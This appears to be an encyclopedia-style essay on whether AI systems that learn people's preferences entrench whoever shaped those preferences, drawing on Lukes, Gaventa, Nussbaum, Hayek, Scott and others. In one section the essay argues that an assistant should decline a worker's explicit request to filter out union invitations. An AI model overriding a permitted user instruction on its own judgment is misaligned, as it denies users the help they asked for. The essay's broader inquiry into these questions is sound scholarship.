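# Manipulated preferences and AI: would systems that serve what people say they want strengthen those who shaped the wants?

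## Preferences, manipulation and AI systems that learn what people want

Developers train many AI systems to work out what people want and supply it. A video service picks the next clip based on what a viewer has watched, and a chatbot answers in a style that earlier users rated highly. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has mostly taken people's wants as given. But people get their wants partly from parents, schools, employers, advertisers and governments, and some of these shape wants on purpose, for their own benefit. A system that faithfully serves a person might then also advance the aims of whoever shaped her wants. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far this happens and what an AI should do about it, and some of the disagreement arises because they use "preference" to mean several different things.

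### What people want, say and choose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. Other people cannot see the ranking directly, so they have to go by what the person says or does.

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, in an instruction, a rating or a survey answer. A revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants. A woman who tells her doctor that she wants to eat less sugar but buys a chocolate bar every evening has stated one preference and revealed another. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without mentioning mental states. In the simplest version of the method, a person counts as liking X at least as much as Y if she ever picks X when Y is also on offer.

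That rule can easily give the wrong answer. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl, though she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who saw both situations and applied the rule would have to conclude that Erna likes having an apple and having nothing equally well. What people say they want can also differ from what they choose for years. *Position* (2026), which favours aligning AI with people's aspirations, argues that raw preferences often reproduce failings that people say they want to escape.

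An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk or shifted to fit poor options. A tenant who will never afford a house with a garden may slowly come to think of gardens as a chore. The philosopher Jon Elster took the fable of the fox and the grapes as his model: the fox cannot reach the grapes, decides that they are sour, and stops wanting them. The preface to a reissue of his *Sour Grapes* (2016) attributes this change to a "blind causal mechanism". LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, the change is an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. This process does not require a manipulator. A landlord may profit from the tenant's resignation, and someone may be to blame for the housing shortage, but the tenant's wants would have adjusted in the same way to a shortage that nobody planned.

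An implanted preference is one that another party deliberately caused, for that party's own ends, by means that bypass or distort the person's judgment. For example, an energy-drink firm might pay a popular pupil to drink its product at school and pretend that she simply likes it, so that her classmates start to want it too. The condition about judgment is needed because much deliberate influence is open, and many people approve of it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point to schools that set out to instil fairness and tolerance, and to public health campaigns against smoking. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, likewise distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. It is hard to say where persuasion becomes manipulation, and philosophers have proposed competing tests.

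Preference falsification means expressing a preference one does not hold, because of social or political pressure. A guest who finds the roast inedible praises it and asks for the recipe, but the guest's taste in food has not changed. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the economist and political scientist Timur Kuran, who contrasts the "public preference" that a person conveys to others with the private one she would express without the pressure. The first example in Hidden Brain's interview with Kuran, *A Conspiracy of Silence*, is also what people say when they visit friends and neighbours for dinner, but the same mechanism can operate in a dictatorship, where the penalty for candour is much worse.

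A person's actual wants can look mistaken when compared with her idealised preferences or her real interests. Her idealised preferences are what she would want after some correction, such as full information or free reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines them as what she would want after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning. The encyclopedia adds that there seems to be no easy way to find out what that would be. Her real interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. Theories differ on whether that depends on her material conditions, her state of mind or the satisfaction of her wishes, and the last of these again defines her interests by her preferences.

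### How AI systems learn preferences

Preference learning means training an AI to infer what people want from their behaviour, ratings or statements, and to act on it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and searches for the behaviour that earns the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, which is one method of preference learning, the program instead observes behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it. A recommender system makes a similar but cruder inference when it treats a clip watched to the end as one the viewer liked.

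It is hard to infer what people want from their choices because people make mistakes. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a chess player who blunders into a forced loss. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she had wanted to lose. The machine therefore also needs an account of how people actually decide, which has to come from somewhere other than the choices it is meant to interpret.

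Chatbots learn mainly from judgments that people give on request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal on how the law should define manipulation, says that recommender systems learn revealed preferences, while human-feedback methods learn stated ones. Users also state preferences to an assistant more directly, by giving it instructions. According to Kanwal and Tran, inverse reinforcement learning and human-feedback training differ a great deal technically, but both assume that a single objective can represent what people want and that its authority does not change over time.

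Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has built a general theory of safe AI on preference learning. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
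3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything from pizza toppings to the survival of the species. In a passage of the book that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that he chose the word over "values" because he does not want designers to install a moral code of their own. He wants machines to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer. He uses "behaviour" just as broadly, and his list of evidence includes choices, inaction, commands, requests, artefacts and social structures.

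The assistance game is a mathematical model of the principles. In its simplest form, it has two players, a human and a robot, who share one payoff. Only the human knows what the payoff depends on, although the robot's job is to maximise it. The robot starts with a range of guesses about her preferences, each with a probability, and revises them as she acts. Because she knows the robot is learning, she may act in order to teach it.

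Russell's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), give an example in which a woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. She can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each, and a robot will then make ninety of one kind or fifty of each. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth $1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes ninety more, bringing the total to $46.92. Her best move is to make one of each. This gives up two cents on her own turn but shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent, so it makes fifty of each and the total is $51.

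Russell's hopes for the approach rest largely on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that may be wrong about what the human wants has a reason to ask permission and to let her switch it off, since her reaching for the switch is evidence about what she wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on making such games solvable at scale, mentions another advantage over human-feedback training: the assistant's success depends on what the person really wants rather than on the rating she gives, which removes an incentive to deceive her. It also gives two reasons why so few researchers train assistants this way. Reasoning under uncertainty about a person's goals takes a great deal of computation, and the method needs an accurate model of how people respond to what the assistant does.

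The basic assistance game does not represent where a preference came from. In the theoretical paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), "nature" fixes the human's preferences for every round before play begins, though they may differ between rounds. The assistant sees her actions but never her preferences. "Nature" is the game theorist's name for whatever sets the starting conditions, which includes a newspaper owner's twenty-year campaign as well as a person's temperament.

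### An open problem on Russell's own list

Russell accepts that experience changes people's preferences. The 2019 slides list "plastic/adaptive preferences" among the difficulties that real humans pose, and in *If We Succeed* he calls this plasticity very important and says it still needs research. Infants have nothing like an adult's preferences. Russell suspects that children acquire theirs partly by a process like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing whatever preferences would explain the behaviour of the people around them. If he is right, everyone's preferences develop partly through other people's influence, so a want cannot be suspect merely because it has an outside source.

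He raises two problems. The first is whether a machine should serve the woman of 2022, the woman of 2035, or some average of the two. The second is that the machine might gradually change her preferences until they are easier to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues built a formal model that allows for such changes and used it to compare eight definitions of alignment. Each definition either led to influence that people may not want or was too cautious to be very useful.

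The machine causes that second problem. Russell then adds, almost in passing, that human societies already have a similar problem, since "culture and propaganda mold the preferences of humans" so that they comply with existing power structures. This may happen before an AI system is introduced, so a system that never influenced anyone could still act on preferences shaped in this way.

### The company town

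Suppose a worker lives in a town whose only large employer also funds the school and owns the local paper. She tells her AI assistant that she does not want to join a union and asks it to turn down all invitations.

She may have read, since childhood, a newspaper whose owner kept out every favourable story about unions, in which case her preference may be implanted. Or she may have worked at a unionised plant in another state, disliked the strike votes, thought the dues poor value and reached her view herself. Perhaps union drives in the town have failed for so long that she has stopped wanting what she does not expect to get, which would be an adaptive preference even if the company never aimed at it. She may also want to join but be typing on a work phone that she thinks her manager can read. Her instruction to the assistant is identical in all these cases. If she also went to two union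 barbecues last month, her revealed preference may not match her stated one, or she may have gone for reasons unrelated to the union.

The dominant party could instead be a union that controls hiring at the plant, pays for the school and owns the paper. A worker there tells her assistant that she wants to remain a member and asks it to delete anything from the group that campaigns against the union. Anyone who thinks the two assistants should behave differently needs a reason other than liking or disliking unions.

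### The argument in four steps

The worry about such cases can be stated as an argument. A powerful actor here means a state, firm, employer, movement or individual that can shape the information, options or schooling of many people.

1. Powerful actors can implant preferences. This is a causal claim about people, so it needs evidence of cause: studies that compare people who met a given textbook, broadcast or campaign with similar people who did not, and that check whether the difference lasts. The studies must also show that the want itself changed, and not just what people dared to say. A further complication comes from the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who argued in 1977 that much apparent change of taste, the effects of marketing included, is really a change of information on top of stable preferences. If the paper persuaded the worker that dues would swallow a third of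 her wages, she may want exactly what she always wanted, which is decent take-home pay, and be wrong about how to get it. Finally, to call the result implanted, one needs evidence about the actor's purpose and methods.

2. Data on behaviour do not mark which preferences powerful actors implanted. This concerns what a given body of evidence can establish. Part of the support has to be mathematical, from proofs about what observed choices can and cannot determine, and part has to come from experiments that test whether richer data, such as a person's history or a long conversation with her, make any difference.

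3. A system built to satisfy preferences will satisfy the implanted ones too. For an idealised system this is a matter of reading its objective and seeing whether anything in it depends on a preference's origin. For products on sale it is an empirical matter, because companies also train assistants to follow other rules, and only tests of actual behaviour can show what an assistant does with a request like the worker's.

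4. By satisfying them, the system strengthens the actors who implanted them. This needs a comparison. The employer in the company town was strong before anyone there had an AI assistant, so it is not enough to find that it is strong afterwards. The claim is one of entrenchment, meaning that an existing distribution of power or opinion becomes harder to change than it would otherwise have been. To support it, researchers would have to follow many people over time and compare them with people who had no assistant, or had one that worked on a different principle.

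All four steps are descriptive, so someone could accept them all and still hold that the assistant should do as the worker asks. A conclusion about how AI ought to behave also requires a moral premise about what an assistant owes the worker as she is and what, if anything, it owes the person she would have been in a different town.

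## The view that serving people's wants serves whoever shaped them

People who hold this view accept all four steps of the argument, and they think that implanting preferences is a normal part of politics and commerce, not just of cults and dictatorships. Most of their reasoning is older than modern AI. Political scientists developed some of it to explain why people who do badly out of an arrangement so often fail to object to it. Economists and philosophers were trying to explain why people can get what they want and still live badly.

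### Power over what people want

In *Power* (2005), an enlarged edition of his 1974 book, the sociologist Steven Lukes compares three ways of finding out who has power. The simplest is to watch open conflicts and record who wins. Robert Dahl did this in New Haven in the 1950s, following decisions on urban renewal, schools and party nominations. Different people won on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

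Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl's method misses every issue that never comes to a decision. Powerful people can keep the agenda to safe subjects. In Baltimore, for example, the mayor and business leaders made appointments and set up task forces that kept black residents' demands from becoming a political threat. But Bachrach and Baratz still looked for grievances, and they thought a researcher who found none, open or hidden, had to presume that people agreed with the way things were.

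Lukes thinks that presumption is a mistake. One person can exercise power over another by making him act against his wishes, but also by "influencing, shaping or determining his very wants". Control of information, the mass media and upbringing can all do this. People may then accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, or because they think it natural or ordained by God. Kwantlen Polytechnic University's *Dimensions of power*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of an employee who has come to believe that hard work is a virtue and so willingly works an unpaid weekend when the company asks.

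All three dimensions could operate in the company town. If the company defeats the union in a vote on recognition, it has won an open conflict. If it pressures the council to prevent a vote, it has kept the issue off the agenda, though workers may still complain about it in the bar. If a generation has grown up on the company's newspaper and sees no point in a union, nobody complains, because the company has closed the gap between what workers want and what they get by changing what they want. Elections, surveys and records of people's choices would all show contentment, and preference-learning systems train on similar kinds of evidence.

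Lukes can say that contented people are losing out only if their interests can differ from their wants. He says that a liberal takes people's wants as they are. A radical, in his sense, holds that a system that works against people may produce their wants, and identifies their interests with what they would prefer if they were able to make the choice. This standard is still a preference, but nobody can observe it directly.

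Dahl's defenders attacked this point. Nelson Polsby argued that infinitely many things fail to happen in any town, and that outsiders should not decide which of them the residents ought to have wanted. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people do not act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and the researcher cannot tell which. Lukes replies that the researcher has to show both that these people would have thought or acted differently without the powerful actor and how the actor prevented it.

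His main example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in American cities. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had a strong party organisation and a single steel company, US Steel, which had built the town. US Steel hardly needed to intervene. For years nobody raised the issue effectively because people anticipated how the company would react. Its executives would agree with campaigners that pollution was terrible and then do nothing. Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

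This is good evidence that a company can keep an issue off the agenda, but much weaker evidence that it can change what people want, since the residents of Gary presumably never wanted to breathe soot. Lukes places the study on the borderline between the two. His claim about the residents' preferences also assumes that clean air would not put them out of work. A steelworker who expected to lose his job over it might have weighed the matter sensibly and kept quiet.

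Lukes accepts that the argument is harder to make where people appear to endorse their position. He suggests looking at what they do when control suddenly loosens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and at what they do in ordinary times when they see a chance to escape that position. In India, lower castes have often adopted Brahmin customs to rise, and Untouchables have converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. This behaviour suggests that the caste system is not the genuine consensus many people have taken it for, though Lukes says evidence of this kind can never be conclusive.

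The converts may also have been hiding resentment of their rank all along, which would be preference falsification. The political scientist James Scott thinks much apparent acceptance is like this.

Lukes's idea of power is also broader than implanting preferences. He allows that institutions can exercise power through inaction, and without anyone intending the result, as long as they could have found out what effect they were having. A newspaper owner who sincerely believes that his readers find unions boring could exercise power over them in Lukes's sense without implanting a preference in them.

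### Quiet in a mining valley

The political scientist John Gaventa applied Lukes's ideas to a single place over several decades. His *Power and Powerlessness* (1982, first published in 1980) is about the Clear Fork Valley in the Appalachian coalfields of Kentucky and Tennessee. The conference paper *Extending Gaventa* explains that a multinational company, the American Association, held most of the valley's land and coal. The residents were poor despite the valley's great mineral wealth, yet for long periods they did little to challenge the company openly.

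Gaventa concluded that the mountain people were quiet because of power, not because they were content or culturally fatalistic. He argued that Lukes's three dimensions of power reinforce one another over time. The powerful side wins the open conflicts. People who have lost repeatedly stop raising the matter because they expect to lose again. After years of silence, many come to doubt that they have a claim at all, and a younger generation may never consider the question, which leaves the company with no open conflict to win.

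Gaventa relies largely on history to argue that the residents' quiet was not consent. He starts with the company's arrival and the making of a company valley, then covers the rise of union protest between 1929 and 1933 and its suppression, and then turns to local voting and the issues missing from local politics. The protests would be hard to explain if the residents had simply been content by temperament. Because the quiet followed a defeat, the defeat is a plausible cause of it. Gaventa also examines a reform movement inside the United Mine Workers, the miners' own union, so the employer is not the only powerful organisation in the book.

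The sequence is suggestive, but it does not settle what the residents privately wanted. A miner who saw the protests of the early 1930s fail might have stopped wanting change, or he might have wanted it as much as ever and correctly decided that he would lose. With only one valley, it is hard to separate the effect of the defeat from everything else that happened there in forty years. Gaventa (2019), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, returned to the region and instead emphasized the widespread resistance he finds there, both in the past and today. If he is right, power over wants was at most partial, even in a place that seems especially open to it.

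### Wants that shrink to fit

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum begin with deprivation rather than power. One of Sen's examples, which Nussbaum retells in *Women and Human Development* (2000), is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Sen's explanation is that people who quietly accept a bad situation also report less dissatisfaction with it. A planner who relied on the survey would therefore have directed medical care to the widowers.

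Nussbaum adds her own cases from India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and could not get promoted. She did not protest or think she was being wronged. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had not considered themselves malnourished until a government programme arrived. Afterwards they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

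Nussbaum calls Vasanti's adaptation the shallowest of these, because Vasanti had wanted the violence to stop all along but lacked the idea that she had a right not to be abused. A system that learned preferences only by watching her behaviour would have seen a woman choosing to stay with her husband. It might have learned a good deal more by asking her. Asking Jayamma about her pay would have helped much less, and asking had failed with the widows near Calcutta.

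Some adaptive preferences should count. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave this up when she saw that she could not do it. The psychological process is the same as the fox's change of heart about the grapes, but it did her no harm that needs correcting. Nussbaum argues that Elster's account cannot distinguish her case from that of a serf who stops wanting political equality. Distinguishing them requires a view about which goods people are entitled to. Hers is a list of central capabilities, such as adequate nutrition and bodily safety, that every person should be able to have. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of what an adaptive preference is. If Nussbaum is right that the list is what distinguishes the two cases, then no amount of data about a person's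 choices will show which of their adaptations matter.

Jayamma, like the tenant who came to think of gardens as a chore, may have adapted without anyone intending it. These cases therefore mostly support the weaker claim that serving people's wants can serve whoever benefits from them. Nussbaum finds the stronger claim, that it serves whoever shaped the wants, in John Stuart Mill. He wrote in *The Subjection of Women* that men wanted from a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one" and turned the whole of education to that purpose. On Mill's account, the men who benefited from women's submissiveness had deliberately produced it.

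Nussbaum also takes up the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that because laws and institutions help to form people's preferences, it is circular to defend those laws by saying that people prefer them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had found the same circularity in economists' common defence of ever-growing production, that it satisfied people's wants. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), he argued that in a rich country producers create many of the wants they satisfy, directly through advertising and salesmanship, and indirectly because people come to want what their neighbours have. He called this the dependence effect. A hungry man wants bread without seeing an advertisement, but if a firm has to create the desire for a new breakfast cereal, the cereal's sales are poor evidence that anyone was worse off without it.

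Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith that people acquire nearly all their wants from others, including the taste for good books. But Galbraith's argument requires only that some wants depend on the seller. A shopping assistant that learns from purchases would treat a want created by advertising as part of its user's taste and help her act on it.

### Opinion as something to choose

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, builds a mathematical model of which opinions a powerful actor would want people to have, and in it the actor often does not want them to agree with it. An elite, meaning whoever governs, needs majority support to carry out a policy and can pay to change how many people support it. It does not know which policy it will favour next year, and opinion stays the same until someone changes it. The elite therefore chooses how divided opinion should be, partly based on how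 useful that division will be later.

There are two possible policies, 0 and 1, and p is the share of the public that supports policy 1. In each period, circumstances (s) determine which policy the elite wants. It wants policy 1 with probability π, regardless of what it wanted before. It gets its way if a majority agrees or if the public is split exactly in half, and getting its way is worth H. Moving support from p to p′ costs c(p′ − p). This cost is the same in both directions, and it rises more than proportionally with the size of the shift, so that moving twenty points costs more than twice as much as moving ten. The future counts at a discount β. The value to the elite of starting a period with support p in circumstances s is then

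V(p, s) = max over p′ of { u(p′, s) − c(p′ − p) + β [π V(p′, 1) + (1 − π) V(p′, 0)] }

where u is H if the elite gets its way and 0 if not. The three parts are what the elite gains now, what it pays for persuasion, and what the new state of opinion will be worth later. Kunievsky proves that the best choice always satisfies

|p′ − ½| ≤ |p − ½|

A single elite either leaves public opinion unchanged or moves it towards an even split. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull", using "polarisation" to mean how far the public is from unanimity.

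Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that H is 1, that shifting a share x of the public costs 25x², and that the elite values two periods equally and is equally likely to want either policy in each. In the first period it wants policy 1, and 65% of the public agrees. If it leaves public opinion alone and then changes its mind, it will have to shift 15% of the public, at a cost of 0.56. It does better to spend 0.06 now on shrinking its own majority to 60%, because reversing that majority would cost only 0.25.

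Kunievsky models AI as a reduction in the cost of persuasion. The largest shift worth paying for in a single period is Δ, defined by c(Δ) = H. In the example it is 20 percentage points, and it would be about 28 if persuasion became half as expensive. Kunievsky also proves that when persuasion is cheaper, a single elite moves opinion at least as far towards the even split at each step. The proof changes the cost of today's move but holds the value of every future position fixed, so strictly speaking it does not cover a permanent fall in costs. Permanently halving costs in the example would leave the first move unchanged, from 65% to 60%, because present and future persuasion would become cheaper together. For permanent changes, Kunievsky relies on computed solutions in which cost rises with the square of the shift. In these solutions, an elite with cheap persuasion intervenes across a much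 wider range of starting opinions.

The result can reverse when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, because an evenly split public is also easy for the next elite to steer. Suppose the elite in the example must hand over to a rival after the first period. If it leaves support at 65%, the rival can reverse the majority at a cost of 0.56 and will do so whenever that suits it. If the elite spends 0.06 to raise support to 70%, reversal would cost the rival 1, the most it could gain, so in the model the rival leaves opinion alone. The elite therefore enlarges its majority, whereas it would have shrunk it to 60% if it ruled alone. Kunievsky calls the positions at ½ + Δ and ½ − Δ "semi-locks".

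Cheaper persuasion then has two opposing effects. In the two-period game, an elite that still finds locking worthwhile must push the public closer to unanimity for the lock to hold. Halving the costs moves the lock in the example from 70% to about 78%. But if persuasion becomes cheap enough, the rival can profitably overturn even a unanimous public, so no lock holds. Kunievsky solves the long-run version only numerically, over 600 periods. In that version, neither side tries to change opinion across wide ranges when persuasion costs are high, but the public moves to an even split when they are low.

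These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, only the elite in office can move opinion, and people do not resist persuasion, change their minds unprompted or listen to the opposition. There are only two policies, and Kunievsky does not test the model against data. The elite need not be selfish, since the mathematics is the same for a benevolent government that wants to follow changing evidence. "Persuasion" covers honest information and rewards for compliance as well as schooling and propaganda, so a shift in p need not involve an implanted preference. Still, the model shows that an actor able to shape opinion may have good reason to keep the public divided, so anyone who looks for manipulation only where everyone agrees may miss some of it.

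### Preferences as a guide for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, brought several of these concerns to AI alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The paper compares six things that an AI could align with, one of which is the preferences that people's behaviour reveals. Gabriel sees practical problems with this option, because many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and behaviour gives little guidance about emergencies and other situations that people rarely face. He also asks why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI does, and makes three objections.

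Gabriel's first objection is that people want things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or a habit of heavily discounting the future. The second is that people have preferences about how others live, and some of these are intrusive or malicious. An AI that counted them automatically could restrict the freedom of the people they are aimed at. The third is that preferences adapt. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that someone who has had a life of misfortune and few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone who grew up in better circumstances. An AI that responds to such preferences could act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

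Suppose a job-matching service had learned from the behaviour of workers at Jayamma's kiln, where women never applied for the better-paid jobs because the kiln did not give them to women. The service would infer that women preferred carrying bricks and would stop showing them anything else. It would then be applying the kiln owner's rule, and might continue after he had dropped it, even though nobody had programmed it to discriminate and its predictions might be very accurate.

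Gabriel says the same problem arises if an AI combines preferences with people's stated intentions. The survey near Calcutta suggests why, since the widows' adaptation showed in what they said. Gabriel's argument is philosophical, and he does not measure how often real systems make this mistake. He proposes that AI should follow principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

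### What the assistant should do for the worker

None of these writers discusses an assistant that manages a worker's inbox, but their reasoning applies fairly clearly to the woman in the company town who wants all union invitations turned down. Her request would not settle the matter. Lukes would look to what she would prefer if she were able to make the choice, and that requires evidence about her and people like her. If she has worked at a unionised plant and disliked it, the assistant should do as she asks. If workers avoid unions just as often in similar towns with several employers and an independent newspaper, there is little reason to think that the company's paper shaped her preference.

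But suppose workers elsewhere join in large numbers, and the owner of her newspaper has kept out every favourable story about unions. The assistant would now be keeping out the invitations too, and with them the best evidence about what she wants. Lukes looks at how people respond when they see an opportunity, and she cannot respond to invitations she never sees. A system that learned from her behaviour would record another year without any interest in unions and become more confident in its estimate of what she wants.

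On this view, the assistant should not set up a permanent filter just because she asked for one. It could leave the invitations where she can find them and tell her that her employer owns the local paper, but it should not sign her up. Nussbaum rejects the idea that experts can decide what is good for people without regard to what they want, and she gives weight to the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh were glad of the changes and would not have gone back. In the town where the union owns the paper, the worker who wants to delete everything from the anti-union group should get the same treatment.

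## The view that AI should serve preferences as people express them

The opposite view is that the assistant should turn down the union invitations because the worker asked it to. Its supporters can accept that newspapers and employers influence what people want, but they deny that this entitles anyone else to treat the worker's request as less than fully hers. Mark Pennington, in *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, compares Sen's treatment of adaptive preferences with the argument for "nudges", according to which people eat fatty diets and save too little because of mental biases. In both cases, he says, a theorist finds a gap between what people express and what is good for them, and assumes that policy can close it by nudging or educating them.

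The main arguments for this view come from people with little else in common, including a free-market economist, a scholar of peasant resistance and a feminist philosopher. Few of them would want an assistant to do whatever it is told.

### Where a want came from

Galbraith argued that if producers create the wants they satisfy, those wants cannot be urgent. Hayek's *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961, reposted in 2012) accepts that people learn most of their wants from others, but argues that this doesn't show how much those wants matter. Probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, so by Galbraith's reasoning literature would be worth very little. Hayek says his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope is not "original with myself". Schools instil such tastes on purpose, and some employ writers to do it,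 but a pupil's love of poetry can be real even if it comes only from her teachers.

This is a good reason not to discount a want merely because someone learned it. The worker may have picked up her view of unions from her father and the local paper, but a committed union member probably picked up his in much the same way. A rule that discounted learned wants would discount what both of them want, along with nearly everything else anyone wants.

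But not all learned wants depend on deception, and Hayek's argument does not cover those that do. A teacher who assigns *Pride and Prejudice* lets her pupils judge the book for themselves and compare it with others in the library. Suppose instead that the company's newspaper reports that union dues would cost the worker a day's pay every week, when the true figure is an hour's. Her dislike of the union then rests partly on a false number and might weaken if she saw the right one. Or suppose that the paper prints nothing false, but for twenty years leaves out every strike that ended in a pay rise. She may have no false beliefs, but she has never had a fair chance to compare the two sides. In both cases the owner, unlike the teacher, has interfered with the worker's ability to find out whether she agrees with him. That would be objectionable even if staying out of the union suited her.

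Hayek complains that Galbraith slides from saying that wants depend on production to implying that producers determine them. He writes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thinks no producer can, because each one competes with the others and with many other influences, and the consumer still chooses among their offers. He grants that sellers often persuade people to spend unwisely, but he does not think this justifies coercing people to spend their income on purposes that Galbraith approves of.

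The company town has much less of the competition on which Hayek relies. He argues that even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the much more powerful example of other consumers would soon offset it. This is plausible if her neighbours have heard from different producers. If they all grew up on the same newspaper, their example is more likely to reinforce that producer's pressure. A cousin who works at a unionised plant in another state would help her more than a street of people who read what she reads.

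Hayek's argument is a good defense of the worker's preference in a city with several employers and rival newspapers, but a much weaker one in a town where one owner controls most of what people hear.

### What people say in private

People who seem content may also be keeping their opinions to themselves. James Scott argues that this is common among people who live under domination. As Chantraine (2008) summarises him in *Dans le dos du pouvoir*, living under tyranny is more a matter of often having to keep quiet in public, while resisting out of sight of those in power, than of believing an ideology that justifies the social order. Scott calls what people say in front of the powerful the "public transcript" and their criticism out of earshot the "hidden transcript".

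People express some of the criticism indirectly, through rumour and petty theft, and occasionally someone states it openly. *Thought Provokers*, a blog post on Scott's *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), quotes him on the rare moments when this happens "directly and publicly in the teeth of power". If Scott is right, many of the people who speak up when control loosens, as Lukes describes, already wanted change but had not felt safe saying so.

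In 1980, the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner criticized the idea of a dominant ideology on different grounds, arguing that ruling ideas do more to unite an elite than to persuade the people it rules. If that holds in the company town, the plant manager is the person most likely to believe what the company says about unions, while a worker may keep quiet only because she needs her wages.

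Such a worker already knows what she wants but lacks a safe place to say it, so an assistant that tried to correct her preferences would be solving the wrong problem. A system that learns from what workers type on company devices will learn the public transcript, no matter how sophisticated its model of human error is. It would do better to learn from conversations that the employer cannot read.

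A researcher could check how much of the town's quiet is preference falsification by asking workers about the union twice, once with their names attached and once anonymously. If support rises from 20% to 60%, most of the missing support was hidden, and the company had changed what people said much more than what they wanted. If support stays at 20%, the survey has found no hidden support. The workers may dislike the union for good reasons, or twenty years of the newspaper may have turned them against it, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

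Those who worry about power over wants can argue that speaking privately reveals only what a person already thinks. A worker who has never heard of a union that improved anything will not mention one, even to her closest friend, and the women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh could not have been hiding that they were malnourished, because they did not know it.

This remedy also needs a clearer line between public and private than Scott draws. In an interview, The Conversation's *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, he says that hidden transcripts exist in each layer of a group and in every situation, and he compares them to ordinary politeness, which often misrepresents what people think. People reveal their hidden transcripts only gradually, as trust grows. A worker who dislikes unions may find it easy to tell her manager so and very hard to tell a bar full of her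 workmates. An assistant is one more listener, and she may not know who else can see the conversation.

Still, fear is a simpler explanation of a worker's silence than altered wants, and it is often easier to test. Anyone who suspects that the company has shaped her preferences should first find out whether she would say the same thing in private.

### Sensible choices from a bad menu

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, re-examines Nussbaum's cases and argues that most of the women in them never adapted their preferences. For Baber, a person prefers X to Y if she would choose X after careful thought, given all the relevant information. Baber thinks Nussbaum uses "desire" to mean a felt craving. Baber, a dieter, has trained herself to walk past the cheese at the supermarket and no longer craves it, but she would eat it if she could do so without gaining weight. She has lost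 the desire but kept the preference. The same is true of the fox in the fable, who would jump for the grapes if they came within reach.

Baber sets out what Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, probably prefers, from best to worst:

1. A better job and no feelings of outrage
2. Her current job and no feelings of outrage
3. Her current job and feelings of outrage

The better job was not available to Jayamma, so it made sense to take the one she could get and not waste energy on anger. She judged her prospects by what happened to other women like her, which is how most people judge theirs. Nussbaum says Jayamma seemed not to see herself as someone with rights. Baber calls this highly speculative, because Nussbaum had not discussed with these women what they believed their rights were.

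Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. She most wanted a home without beatings, but she preferred a home with occasional beatings to no home, and she believed that these last two were her only options. When she left, her family took her back, although custom was against it. On Baber's reading, she knew what she wanted but was mistaken about her options.

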